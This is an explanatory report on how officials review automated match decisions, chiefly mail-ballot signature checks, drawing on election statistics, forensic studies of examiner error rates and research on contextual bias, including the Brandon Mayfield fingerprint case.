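# Human review of automated match decisions in public administration

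## How does an automated match become an official decision?

In human review of automated match decisions, an official confirms or overturns a computer's finding about whether two records belong to the same person. Election offices compare the signature on a mail ballot envelope with one on file. Passport and licensing agencies compare faces, and agencies that run benefits, immigration and voter rolls compare database entries. When the software flags a problem, a reviewer, often a clerk or temporary worker with brief training, decides what happens to the case. An uncorrected mistake can deprive someone of a vote, a payment or a legal status. The process is unusually easy to study for mail ballots in the United States, because state rules spell out the steps and officials publish the results.

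### Scores, thresholds and flags

An automated match compares a new item with a reference record, which is the signature, photograph or database entry that the office already holds. Software converts both into measurements. These might be the slant, spacing and proportions of the letters for a signature, or a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from the image for a face. The software then uses the measurements to compute a match score, a number for how alike the two items are.

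To turn a score into a match or a mismatch, the vendor or the office has to choose a threshold, the score that separates the two. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 70, an envelope that scores 71 passes and one that scores 69 does not, though the two resemble their reference records about equally well. A flag is a case that the system marks as suspect and passes on for action or review.

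A false rejection happens when an office rejects a genuine item or an eligible person, and a false acceptance happens when it accepts an item that is not genuine or a person who is not eligible. No threshold eliminates both errors. People sign differently from one day to the next, and a good imitation can look closer to the reference record than the voter's own signature does after a wrist injury. A stricter threshold on a signature system stops more forgeries but also turns away more genuine voters, so the right setting depends partly on how people will handle the cases that fail.

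### Verification, search and record linkage

The same vocabulary covers three tasks that go wrong in quite different ways.

One-to-one verification tests a claim of identity. The election office uses the name printed on the ballot envelope to find the voter's reference record, and the system makes a single comparison to check whether the signature is that voter's. The result depends heavily on the reference record. An old signature, or one scrawled on an electronic pad, makes a poor standard even with good software.

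A one-to-many search compares a photograph with a whole collection to find out whose face it shows, and returns the closest candidates. Agencies use it when there is no claimed identity, or when they want to test a claimed identity against everybody else in the collection. The number of false matches grows with the size of the collection. If a system wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search through 10 million photographs would return about 100 strangers. These would be the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph, so the reviewer would get the hardest comparisons in the database.

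Record linkage is the task of deciding whether two database rows describe the same person, usually without an image and only from fields such as name, date of birth and address. A common method gives each field a weight. It divides the probability that the field agrees when the rows belong to the same person by the probability that it agrees when they don't, and takes the logarithm of the result. The match score is the sum of these weights. Suppose dates of birth agree in 95 percent of true pairs, and typing errors account for the rest. If birthdays are spread evenly over sixty years, two unrelated adults share a birth date about once in 21,900 times, so agreement is about 21,000 times likelier for a true pair. Agreement on sex is only about twice as likely for a true pair, so it adds little to the score.

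Even strong fields produce false matches on large lists. If 5,000 voters share one common name, they form about 12.5 million pairs. At one chance in 21,900, around 570 pairs of different people will also share a date of birth. An office that links on name and birth date alone will merge their records.

| Task | Example | What raises a flag | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
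| One-to-one verification | Ballot signature against the voter's file | A low score | The voter's own signature fails | Somebody else's signature passes |
| One-to-many search | New licence photograph against all licence holders, to find duplicates | A high score | An honest applicant who resembles a stranger is refused | A person with a second identity gets another licence |
| Record linkage | Voter roll against a list of deaths | A high score | A living voter comes off the roll | A dead person's entry stays on |

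The table also shows that "false positive", the usual engineering term for a wrong yes, can be ambiguous. The systems in the licence and voter-roll examples flag matches, so a false positive is a wrong match and harms a genuine person. A signature system flags mismatches. An election office that thinks of it as a fraud detector will use "false positive" for a genuine voter whose signature failed, while the engineer who built it as a matcher may use the term for a forgery that passed. Two offices could therefore each report a false positive rate of 1 percent and mean opposite errors. This report uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance" from here on because they describe what happens to the person, whether the system flags matches or mismatches.

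### One envelope in Washington State

Washington conducts its elections by mail, and counties send every registered voter a ballot and a return envelope with a line for a signature. When the envelope comes back, county staff compare the voter's signature with the one on file. The signature on file most often comes from the Department of Licensing, which captured it when the voter got a driver's licence or state identity card (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*). These staff take an oath and receive training, and the Washington Secretary of State (2024) instructs counties in a training manual to keep every stage open to public observation.

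If the signatures match, staff take the inner security sleeve out of the signed envelope, which separates the voter's name from the marked ballot. After that, an acceptance is final in practice because nobody can identify the voter's ballot to retrieve it. Some counties also audit accepted signatures, but any audit meant to correct mistakes must happen before staff remove the sleeve.

If the signatures do not seem to match, staff "challenge" the ballot, which can go to a second review inside the office before anyone writes to the voter. If the second reviewer finds a match, they can accept the ballot without any action from the voter. Counties can also resolve common mix-ups without a challenge, such as when a couple sign each other's envelopes. Otherwise, the office mails the voter a letter inviting them to "cure" the problem by proving their identity before the rejection becomes final.

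Any ballots still under challenge go to the county canvassing board on the last day for certifying the election. The board reviews each one before formally rejecting any, but it may take recommendations from the same county staff who questioned the ballot. The three stages of review may therefore not be independent.

*Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) covers this process in five primaries and five general elections from 2020 to 2024. Voters cast 23,912,357 ballots, including those that arrived late, and counties challenged 373,868 (1.6 percent) for a missing or mismatched signature. The rate varied little from year to year and was slightly higher in general elections (1.7 percent) than in primaries (1.4 percent).

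Unlike a missing signature, a mismatch takes judgement to identify. Mismatches made up 79.2 percent of the challenges in general elections and 68.0 percent in primaries. In total, someone initially thought the signature was not the voter's on roughly 280,000 envelopes, or a little over one ballot in a hundred. Allard and colleagues put final rejections for mismatch at about 0.5 percent of ballots cast in a typical election, so more than half of the initial findings of mismatch did not lead to rejection.

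The overall cure rate of about 60 percent is some evidence about the initial checks, but weaker evidence about reviewers than it seems. A second reviewer reversed some of the initial rejections, and voters reversed others by answering the letter. The state's process can label both outcomes "cured", so the rate does not distinguish them. The number of ballots that stayed rejected does not measure forgery either, because a final rejection means that nobody resolved the doubt in time.

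### Where software enters

A county can check signatures without any matching software. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 434-261-052*, a section of the state's administrative code, lets the county auditor, the official in charge of elections, use an approved automated system for the initial review. The system can accept a signature on its own but cannot reject one, because staff must examine by hand any signature it does not accept.

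Washington State's *Washington Regulations § 434-335-615 Examination of signature verification system* requires a system to have adjustable confidence levels, which the county, not the vendor, sets at the level the secretary of state prescribed when approving the system.

Other places had similar arrangements by 2020. According to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021), officials in 31 states and the District of Columbia compared signatures that year. In many of the counties that used software, staff could open and count a ballot after a machine match, but a machine mismatch typically sent it to one or more people for review. If they also found a mismatch, some jurisdictions rejected the ballot, while others passed it to a supervisor or a board. In a survey of 33 California counties, nine used automated matching, and none of them rejected ballots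 on the software's result alone. An executive at Parascript, which sells such software, estimated that about 70 large counties nationwide used automated matching. The estimate is old and comes from a seller, but it suggests that the software was then used mainly in large counties and was not the norm.

Automatic acceptance appeals to big counties because it saves time. Checking half a million envelopes at ten seconds each takes almost 1,400 hours. If software accepts four-fifths of them, people have fewer than 280 hours of checking left. But no person ever sees a forgery that the software accepted, so this kind of review can correct only false rejections. An office that relies on it has no way of learning how many false acceptances there are.

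Under full human review, a person checks every case, so software alone never decides a match. In Miami-Dade County in 2020, a machine scanned each envelope and displayed the signature beside one from the voter's file, and a staff member judged whether they matched. The county hired between 30 and 100 temporary workers for the job, and each spent most of the day looking at valid signatures.

Sampling is an intermediate approach in which the software accepts routine matches and reviewers examine a random share of them. The sample will miss most individual errors, but it lets the office estimate how often the software wrongly accepts a match, which reviewing only flagged cases cannot do. Some Washington counties audit accepted signatures for a similar purpose, although staff made those decisions.

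### The national count

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) reports that 66,867,671 mail ballots were sent out for the November 2024 general election, excluding those for military and overseas voters. Voters returned 47,957,093, and officials rejected 584,463, or 1.2 percent of those returned. The most common reason was a non-matching or incomplete signature, which accounted for 40.7 percent of rejections. Late arrival accounted for 17.8 percent, and a missing voter signature for 10 percent.

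Counted and rejected ballots add up to about 257,000 more than the ballots returned, almost entirely because Alabama and Connecticut reported no figure for returns. The shares for each rejection reason add up to about 121 percent because the Commission leaves out of each calculation the states that gave no data for that reason. Applying 40.7 percent to every rejection would give some 238,000 ballots rejected for a mismatched or incomplete signature. That is probably too high, because states that do not compare signatures may have had nothing to report. The Commission's list of reasons also does not record whether software or a person made the first comparison, so it cannot be used to count how many of these rejections began with a machine.

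The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) reports that 1.5 percent of returned ballots, more than 585,000, entered a cure process. These ballots overlap with the rejected ones but are a different group, and the two are easy to confuse because their totals are close.

Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024*, which compiles the Commission's figures, shows national mail ballot rejection rates of 1.0 percent in 2016, 1.4 in 2018, 0.8 in 2020, 1.5 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2024. In 2024, Arkansas rejected 8.8 percent of the 25,976 mail ballots it received, Indiana rejected 0.2 percent of 1.6 million, and Washington rejected 0.9 percent. These gaps partly reflect deadlines, witness rules and whether a state compares signatures at all, so they are not a reliable measure of the quality of signature checking.

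### Two senses of calibration

Any of these arrangements can be well calibrated in two senses, the first of which concerns the scores. If a system presents its match score as a probability, then nine in ten of the cases it scores at 90 percent should really be the same person. An office can check this by running cases with known answers, sorting them by score, and counting the genuine matches in each group. Many match scores are not probabilities. On a vendor's own scale, 90 may mean only "more alike than 80", and a reviewer would be wrong to read it as a 90 percent chance. Even a score that passes the check is reliable only for a similar mix of cases. A system tuned on a test set in which half the signatures were forged will overstate the risk of forgery in an election where hardly any are.

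The other sense concerns how much checking a case gets, in proportion to how likely and how harmful a mistake would be. Herndon (2026) uses this sense in *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*, a doctoral dissertation critical of current practice, when asking whether states' tools are "calibrated to the actual incidence of fraud". Herndon thinks the tools are too blunt and discard many valid ballots to catch very few forgeries. Herndon also considers the objection that fraud may be rare because the checks deter it. Low detected fraud can't show whether the checks deter fraud or fraud would be rare without them. Herndon proposes keeping some protection but making it less burdensome. This seems right, but how much less burdensome it should be depends on the error rates of the checks themselves.

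Accurate match scores help little if a tired clerk confirms each flag in two seconds, and a crude score does limited damage if every flagged voter gets a careful second look and a phone call. Much of the checking in any election happens before anybody knows the margin, so the stakes are hard to know in advance. In 2024, Adam Gray won California's 13th Congressional District by 187 votes, in a race where, as Herndon notes, officials had identified more than 6,000 ballots rejected for missing or non-matching signatures.

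## How often do people misjudge whether two signatures or prints match?

Election records can't show how often reviewers misjudge signatures, so the best measurements come from forensic science. Researchers have tested trained examiners, who compare handwriting and fingerprints for police and courts, on pairs whose origin the researchers knew.

### How a black-box study works

Researchers collect writing or prints from known people and assemble pairs, some from one person and some from two. Examiners judge each pair without knowing the answer or how many pairs of each kind to expect, and the researchers count the errors. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, uses the term "black box" for studies that measure how accurate decisions are without looking at how people reach them. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president recommended such tests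 for any forensic method that relies on human judgement.

According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, the council wanted evidence on consistency as well as accuracy. Researchers test consistency by giving an examiner the same pair twice and by giving one pair to many examiners.

The error rates apply to the people and pairs in the test, and both may be unusual. Most participants volunteer and know that someone is checking their answers, and the researchers decide how hard the pairs are. Many laboratories have a second examiner check each conclusion, but tests of individuals leave out this step. The tests also don't record how people reach their answers, so they can't explain the errors.

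### Handwriting

In the FBI-funded study *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues gave 86 practising examiners 100 comparisons each to complete over about ten months. Each comparison consisted of digital images of a questioned sample, usually about half a page of writing, and one to five samples from a known writer. The known writer had also written the questioned sample in 44 of the 100 comparisons.

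The researchers made the other 56 hard on purpose. They used software and laypeople to find different writers with similar handwriting, and examiners on the research team threw out the pairs they thought were easy. Some pairs came from twins. The examiners being tested chose one of five answers.

| Examiner's answer | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
|---|---|---|
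| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

In a criminal case, wrongly answering "written", meaning that the person wrote the sample, can incriminate an innocent person. In an election office, the same mistake would be a false acceptance, and wrongly answering "not written" would be a false rejection. Hicklin and colleagues count only definite answers as errors, which gives error rates of 3.1 percent for wrong "written" answers and 1.1 percent for wrong "not written" answers.

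Error rates varied widely between examiners. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 wrong "written" calls, and 44 of the 86 made none. Examiners had rated most of the pairs they wrongly called "written" as easy or obvious, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. They wrongly called twins' handwriting "written" 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for other pairs.

Each examiner who finished the test saw ten of the comparisons twice, usually with about 70 others in between. They gave the same answer both times in 68 percent of repeats, and their two answers were within one step of each other on the scale in 92 percent. They changed from one definite answer to the opposite one in only 1 percent. But they repeated 8 of the 20 wrong "written" answers they had given on a first viewing.

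Different examiners agreed exactly only 40.4 percent of the time, though they rarely contradicted each other outright. When one examiner wrongly answered "written", another examiner looking at the same pair made the same definite mistake 7.9 percent of the time. An independent second opinion should therefore catch most of these errors. This evidence supports a second look only if the second person doesn't know the first decision, and Washington's county canvassing boards do know it.

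Training affected examiners' answers. Hicklin and colleagues compared 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified in court before completing it, with 23 who did not meet that standard. The less trained group gave definite answers 60 percent of the time, against 35 percent for the others, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Their "written" answers were right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the better trained group. The five examiners with the highest rates of wrong "written" answers and the six with the highest rates of wrong "not written" answers were all in the less trained group. The researchers detected no link between accuracy and either years of experience or how often an examiner did this work.

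Linda Mitchell, a certified document examiner who did not work on the study, says in Scientific American's *Forensic Experts Are Surprisingly Good at Telling whether Two Writing Samples Match* that the point of training is "making sure you know what you don't know". The figures are consistent with this, although people who complete long training may have been more careful to begin with.

The study included no signatures, and the researchers believe that all the writers wrote naturally. It therefore measures how well examiners tell similar writers apart, which is a different skill from spotting an imitated signature.

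### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners made far fewer false matches. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair consisted of a latent print, left on an object by accident, and a clearer print from a known finger. The researchers searched an FBI database of prints from more than 58 million people to find difficult pairs from different fingers.

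Fingerprint examiners declared a false match 6 times in 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1 percent, and no two examiners made the same false match. They wrongly ruled out the true source in 7.5 percent of comparisons of matching prints, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. Ulery and colleagues give several reasons why examiners excluded prints much more readily than they identified them, including a professional culture that treats a false match as the more serious mistake. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their definite decisions.

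A newer test produced similar results. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) collected 14,224 answers from 156 examiners. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 percent of answers on prints from different fingers, and wrongly excluded a match in 4.2 percent of answers on prints from the same finger. If prints that examiners judged too poor to compare are left out, as in the older study, the rate of wrong exclusions rises to about 5 percent and the rate of false matches barely changes. One participant made most of the false matches, so without that person the rate could have been less than half as high.

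These rates are a poor guide to errors with signatures. A finger's ridges stay the same even when its prints are smudged or partial, whereas handwriting is a learned movement that varies with the pen, the surface, and the writer's health and mood. The fingerprint results matter here mainly because they show a group of experts making one kind of error much more often than the other.

### Signatures, experts and laypeople

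*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001) describes the most relevant experiment, which is also one of the oldest. Examiners and laypeople each compared six signatures by one writer with six unknown signatures, without knowing how many of the unknown ones were false.

Examiners rejected 7.05 percent of genuine signatures and accepted 0.49 percent of false ones, while laypeople rejected 26.1 percent and accepted 6.47 percent. Laypeople's results did not differ significantly across three payment schemes, so their level of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

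Examiners outperformed laypeople by a wider margin on false signatures than on genuine ones. Laypeople accepted a false signature about 13 times as often as examiners did, but rejected a genuine one less than 4 times as often. Both groups rejected genuine signatures more often than they accepted false ones.

Crot and Marquis (2024) pooled the published studies in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*. For signatures, experts' average error rate was 2.50 percent, with individual studies ranging from 0 to 4.86 percent. Laypeople's was 19.55 percent, with a range from 10.68 to 28 percent. The gap was about the same for longer handwritten texts. A single error rate doesn't show how many errors were false rejections, which an election office most needs to know to judge its effect on voters.

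Crot and Marquis also found that experts gave inconclusive answers in about 22 percent of cases on average, compared with about 8 percent for laypeople, which partly explains the experts' low error rate. The experts' rate of inconclusive answers varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, examiners outperformed 101 novices on signatures of medium and high complexity but not on simple ones. Many people sign with a couple of loops, and a trained examiner may have little advantage over a clerk on such signatures.

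People are not good at recognising even their own signatures from scans. *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)* reports a test in which 100 people each judged ten scanned signatures in their own name, some genuine and some simulated. They averaged 57.6 percent correct, when guessing would give 50, and failed to recognise 241 of the 550 genuine signatures. Many election reviewers also see scanned signatures on their screens, though they have a reference record for comparison.

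### What to do with "no conclusion"

Researchers disagree about how to score an examiner who declines to decide, and the choice can change an error rate several times over. In the handwriting study, examiners gave 3,713 answers about pairs by different writers. They wrongly answered "written" 114 times and answered "no conclusion" 547 times. For pairs by the same writer, they gave 2,863 answers, wrongly answering "not written" 32 times and answering "no conclusion" about 243 times.

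| Treatment of "no conclusion" | Wrong "written", different writers | Wrong "not written", same writer |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 114 of 3,166 = 3.6% | 32 of about 2,620 = 1.2% |
| Counted as correct | 114 of 3,713 = 3.1% | 32 of 2,863 = 1.1% |
| Counted as errors | 661 of 3,713 = 17.8% | about 275 of 2,863 = 9.6% |

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), the psychologist Jeff Kukucka objects to the published figure of 3.1 percent. Kukucka argues that keeping inconclusive answers in the denominator in effect scores them as correct, and that a rate for judgements should include only judgements. Kukucka would also count wrong "probably written" answers as errors, on the grounds that jurors respond to "probably" much as they do to a definite statement. With both changes, Kukucka's figure is 8.2 percent.

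In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) say their analysis doesn't count inconclusive decisions as correct either, because they lower the rate of right answers too. They also deny that the research Kukucka cites on jurors supports the claim. They correct Kukucka's error rate from 8.2 percent to 9.3 percent. This matches their own percentages, in which wrong "written" and "probably written" answers make up 7.9 percent of all answers, or about 9.3 percent when inconclusive answers are excluded.

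Other researchers would count an inconclusive answer as a mistake if the evidence was good enough for a decision. This has some appeal, since an examiner could otherwise get a perfect record by never deciding anything. But someone must then judge whether the evidence was good enough, and the usual proposal is to ask a panel of other examiners, who may also be wrong. *How to make better forensic decisions* argues against allowing inconclusive answers at all, because examiners can use them to avoid deciding any uncertain case.

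Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, think the dispute comes from using only two error rates to describe three possible outcomes. They give the example of a method that always returns "inconclusive", which makes no false matches or false exclusions but is useless. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

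A full table of examiners' answers shows that "no conclusion" carries some information about whether two samples share a source. Handwriting examiners gave that answer 1.7 times as often when the writers were different as when they were the same. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a test of 228 firearm examiners, found a difference in the same direction.

An election office has to either count or reject each ballot. If handwriting examiners worked there and performed as they did in the study, rejecting only on a definite "not written" would turn away 1.1 percent of genuine items and accept 70.4 percent of non-genuine ones. Rejecting on "probably not written" as well would change these figures to 3.2 and 22.6 percent. If "no conclusion" also led to rejection, they would be 11.7 and 7.9 percent. The examiners' skill is the same in all three cases, and the error rates differ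 only because the office treats doubtful judgments differently.

Some states may require an election office to have evidence before it rejects a signature. In a dispute over a 2024 race in Maui County, Hawaii, the lawyer Lance Collins argued that state rules presume a returned envelope is the voter's unless there is evidence otherwise (Fortune, 2024). The state's Supreme Court sided with the county, which had defended its signature checks as lawful. Even where such a presumption exists, an office can still reject signatures, and the presumption's effect depends on how much difference between two signatures reviewers treat as evidence.

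### What carries over to election offices

Reviewers have more in common with the laypeople in these experiments than with the examiners. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they get hours of training, and the county checks millions of signatures within days, according to Votebeat (2024). Linton Mohammed, a forensic document examiner who testifies in ballot cases, told Votebeat, "It's an impossible job". The Los Angeles Times (2020) found that reviewers often receive little or no instruction. *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors* (Herndon, Oskooii and Rios, 2025) reported that Washington had no rule requiring training for reviewers until a 2023 legal settlement required it in certain counties.

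Herndon and colleagues cite reports that many states expect workers to evaluate a signature in as little as five seconds. At that speed, a reviewer would finish 100 comparisons in a little over eight minutes, while the handwriting examiners had ten months to do the same number.

Reviewers also often have fewer known signatures to compare than Kam's participants, who had six and could see how much the writer's signature varied. A reviewer may have only one, perhaps captured on an electronic pad at a licensing office. Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners reached more correct conclusions about some same-writer pairs when they had five known samples instead of one.

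Reviewers clearly reject a much smaller share of genuine signatures than Kam's laypeople, who rejected 26.1 percent. Herndon and colleagues counted 13.7 million Washington ballots from voters with White or Hispanic surnames in six general elections between 2019 and 2024. At a false rejection rate of 26.1 percent, counties would have rejected about 3.6 million of these ballots for mismatched signatures. They rejected fewer than 70,000, or 0.46 percent of ballots from voters with White surnames and 1.03 percent of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames.

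Voters who cured their ballots account for only a little of the difference. According to the figures from Allard and colleagues, Washington counties challenged little more than one ballot in a hundred for a mismatched signature. Even if every challenged signature had been genuine, the false rejection rate before any cures would have been about 1.2 percent. Staff may have resolved some doubts without a formal challenge, but nothing suggests that they did so for a quarter of all envelopes.

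The most likely explanation is that people in a laboratory and people in an election office use different cut-offs for judging a signature false. Kam's participants knew they were being tested on detecting false signatures, so they had good reason to expect some. A reviewer sees thousands of envelopes, nearly all of them genuine, and each rejection means a letter to a voter and more work for the office. Street (2024), in *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections*, found signs that election workers learn from past mistakes and reject fewer signatures as a result. Even for professional examiners, there is limited evidence on the cut-offs they use in real cases, according to *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*.

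A more lenient cut-off leads viewers to accept more false signatures, as a simple model can illustrate. In the model, each signature gives the viewer some impression of difference from the reference record, and the viewer rejects it when the impression is strong enough. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine signatures and one for false ones. Kam's lay error rates put the centres of the curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart, a distance that represents the viewer's skill. If that distance stays the same and the cut-off moves until the viewer rejects only 1.2 percent of genuine signatures, the viewer would accept about 54 percent of the false ones, compared with 6.47 percent in the experiment.

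The 54 percent is not an estimate for any real county. It depends on how good the imitations are and on the shape of the curves far from their centres, where Kam's data are least informative. In some counties, software also accepts some envelopes before anyone looks at them. But the calculation still shows that a low rejection rate does not prove skill, since a reviewer who accepted everything would never reject a genuine voter.

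An online test by Herndon and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a ballot check. They asked 1,797 Washington residents to act as election workers and judge whether 24 pairs of signatures matched, each pair with one signature on paper and one from a digital pad. Every pair was genuine, so any rejection was an error. Participants rejected signatures under Hispanic names more often than those under White names. Because the test included no false signatures, it couldn't measure how many participants would have accepted.

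## What sways an examiner besides the evidence?

In black-box studies, examiners get the items to compare and little else. Examiners at work often know more, such as which crime the police are investigating, whether the suspect has confessed, or what a colleague concluded. Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to the comparison influences an examiner's judgement. Ballot reviewers can have this bias too, since every envelope carries a name and address, and the screen beside it may show the voter's age or party, or an earlier rejection.

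### How an expectation changes the comparison

Information about a case can sway an examiner by setting an expectation. An examiner who hears that a suspect confessed expects the prints to match, so they look for features that agree and give those features more weight than ones that differ. They also interpret ambiguous features as matching. A break in a smudged fingerprint could be the end of a ridge or a spot where the finger left no mark, and the examiner may be tempted to decide which by looking at the same place on the suspect's print. An examiner can do all this without being dishonest, and may sincerely believe that only the prints mattered.

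Stories about a crime seem to sway judgments of ambiguous fingerprints more than clear ones. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed 27 students pairs of prints, half clear and half ambiguous. The students called 47 percent of the ambiguous pairs a match without a story, and 58 percent after reading about violent crimes and seeing photographs of victims. The stories made no difference on clear pairs. The students always judged the pairs without a story first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change.

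Working conditions matter as well. Research cited in guidance from the US standards agency NIST shows that people under time pressure are more inclined to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The guidance covers how things like training, technology and management affect how well handwriting examiners do their job. According to *Handwriting examiners in the digital age* (Press, 2021), 23 outside experts wrote it, including Linton Mohammed, the examiner who called ballot checking an impossible job.

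### Showing examiners their own old cases

Dror and David Charlton tested whether experts would change their minds about fingerprints they had already judged. Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been sure they would not and had told Dror not to waste time on the idea, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a study of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. They had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months without being told when. For each of them, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the same examiner had called a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches.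 A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing. The examiners were told to ignore the story and could take as much time as they wanted.

Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Despite the paper's title, no examiner made an erroneous identification. Examiners instead rejected genuine matches, which in an election office would be false rejections.

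Five people is a small sample, and no comparison group looked at old prints without being told a story. A comparison group matters because examiners change roughly one decision in ten anyway, as the retest by Ulery and colleagues showed. Still, if each of the five had a 10 percent chance of changing their decision, four or more would do so in only about one in 2,000 such experiments. A more serious problem is that the story was extreme, since a colleague who says that a pair is a famous false match has more or less supplied the answer. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the others had changed, about 10 percent would still have proved susceptible (four in 50 is 8 percent). This is a good argument that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary information changes a decision.

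Dror and Charlton then tried milder stories. Six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases, four they had called matches and four they had excluded. Half the pairs came without a story. The others came with one suggesting that the earlier decision was wrong, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

| | Earlier decision: match | Earlier decision: exclusion |
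|---|---|---|
| No story | 1 of 12 changed | 1 of 12 changed |
| Story pointing the other way | 4 of 12 changed | 0 of 12 changed |

The examiners in this experiment changed 4 of 24 decisions after hearing a story and 2 of 24 with no story. Researchers often cite only the first figure, as showing that context changed 17 percent of decisions. If the six changes had fallen at random across the 48 judgements, four or more would have followed a story about one time in three, so the experiment alone is weak evidence. Still, three of the four changes after a story involved hard pairs, and no examiner switched to a match after hearing of a confession. Fingerprint examiners seem easier to talk out of a match than into one, which fits their general caution about false matches.

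### Later tests and the critics

By 2019, nine of the eleven studies on the question had found that details of the case or suspect sway forensic analysts. All four studies on knowing an earlier decision found that it sways them too. In a 2009 test of fingerprint verification, context influenced specialists, and it influenced people with no training more strongly. Ballot reviewers are probably closer to the untrained group.

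People show a similar bias when comparing faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 148 laypeople compared a robber's face, from a real surveillance image, with photographs of three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. The researchers told participants that one lookalike had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time and one had served in the Coast Guard, but assigned these stories at random. Participants rated the man said to have committed similar crimes as the most similar to the robber and chose him most often. Overall, 57 percent chose one of the three men. In a parallel task, randomly assigned machine scores also swayed participants. Most participants did badly when tested on their memory of the details, though, so many may not have been trying hard.

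Context can also help. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found that accuracy and confidence rose when the information pointed towards the truth and fell when it pointed away. Skill at recognising faces did not explain the effect. Even if context is usually right, showing it to examiners is a problem because whoever weighs the evidence afterwards will count it twice. A jury that hears about a confession and a handwriting match will treat them as separate evidence, even if the examiner found the match partly because of the confession.

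Evidence on handwriting is thin. According to NIST, the early work used trainee examiners. A 2014 experiment by Kukucka and Saul Kassin found that a confession influenced handwriting comparisons, but its participants were laypeople. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says that confessions sway handwriting experts, but those experiments can't support so strong a claim.

Critics have asked whether safeguards against bias are worth the cost. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) argues that laboratories should weigh the risk of bias against the expense of safeguards, as they would any business risk. *An inconvenient truth* (2020) calls for more rigorous research in conditions closer to real work. NIST's experts also want more research, including on what examiners lose when a laboratory withholds information, but they think existing studies justify safeguards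 now. Their guidance says that laboratories comparing handwriting must have a written procedure for managing contextual information.

The finding that bias mostly affects hard cases is little reassurance to an election office, because easy signatures pass on the first look and the envelopes that reach a second reviewer tend to be the hard ones.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

After bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints, including one from a plastic bag in a van. An FBI examiner searched a database of more than 47 million people and matched that print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that they did not think the print was Mayfield's, but the FBI stood by its examiners. The authorities held Mayfield for 14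 days and released him after Spanish police matched the print to another man, Daoud. The FBI formally apologised to Mayfield and his family.

Investigators eventually had the true source's prints, so they could check the examiners' work feature by feature. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that the two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. As many as ten features in the Madrid print had counterparts in similar positions on both men's fingers. The size of the database made such a close resemblance more likely, as it does in any one-to-many search.

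But Green had charted 15 matching features, and five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or incomplete ridges that looked like features only to someone who had seen Mayfield's print. Green's earlier work is even better evidence. Before seeing Mayfield's print, Green had marked seven features in the Madrid print to run the search. Afterwards, Green changed the type or position of five of them to agree better with Mayfield's print, although four of those five had been right the first time.

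The Inspector General calls it circular reasoning when an examiner uses the suspect's print to decide what the crime-scene print shows, then counts the agreement as evidence against the suspect. Green told investigators that it was normal practice to disregard the original marks when making the comparison. No rule required examiners to write down what they had seen before the comparison, so they could lose track of which features came from which print.

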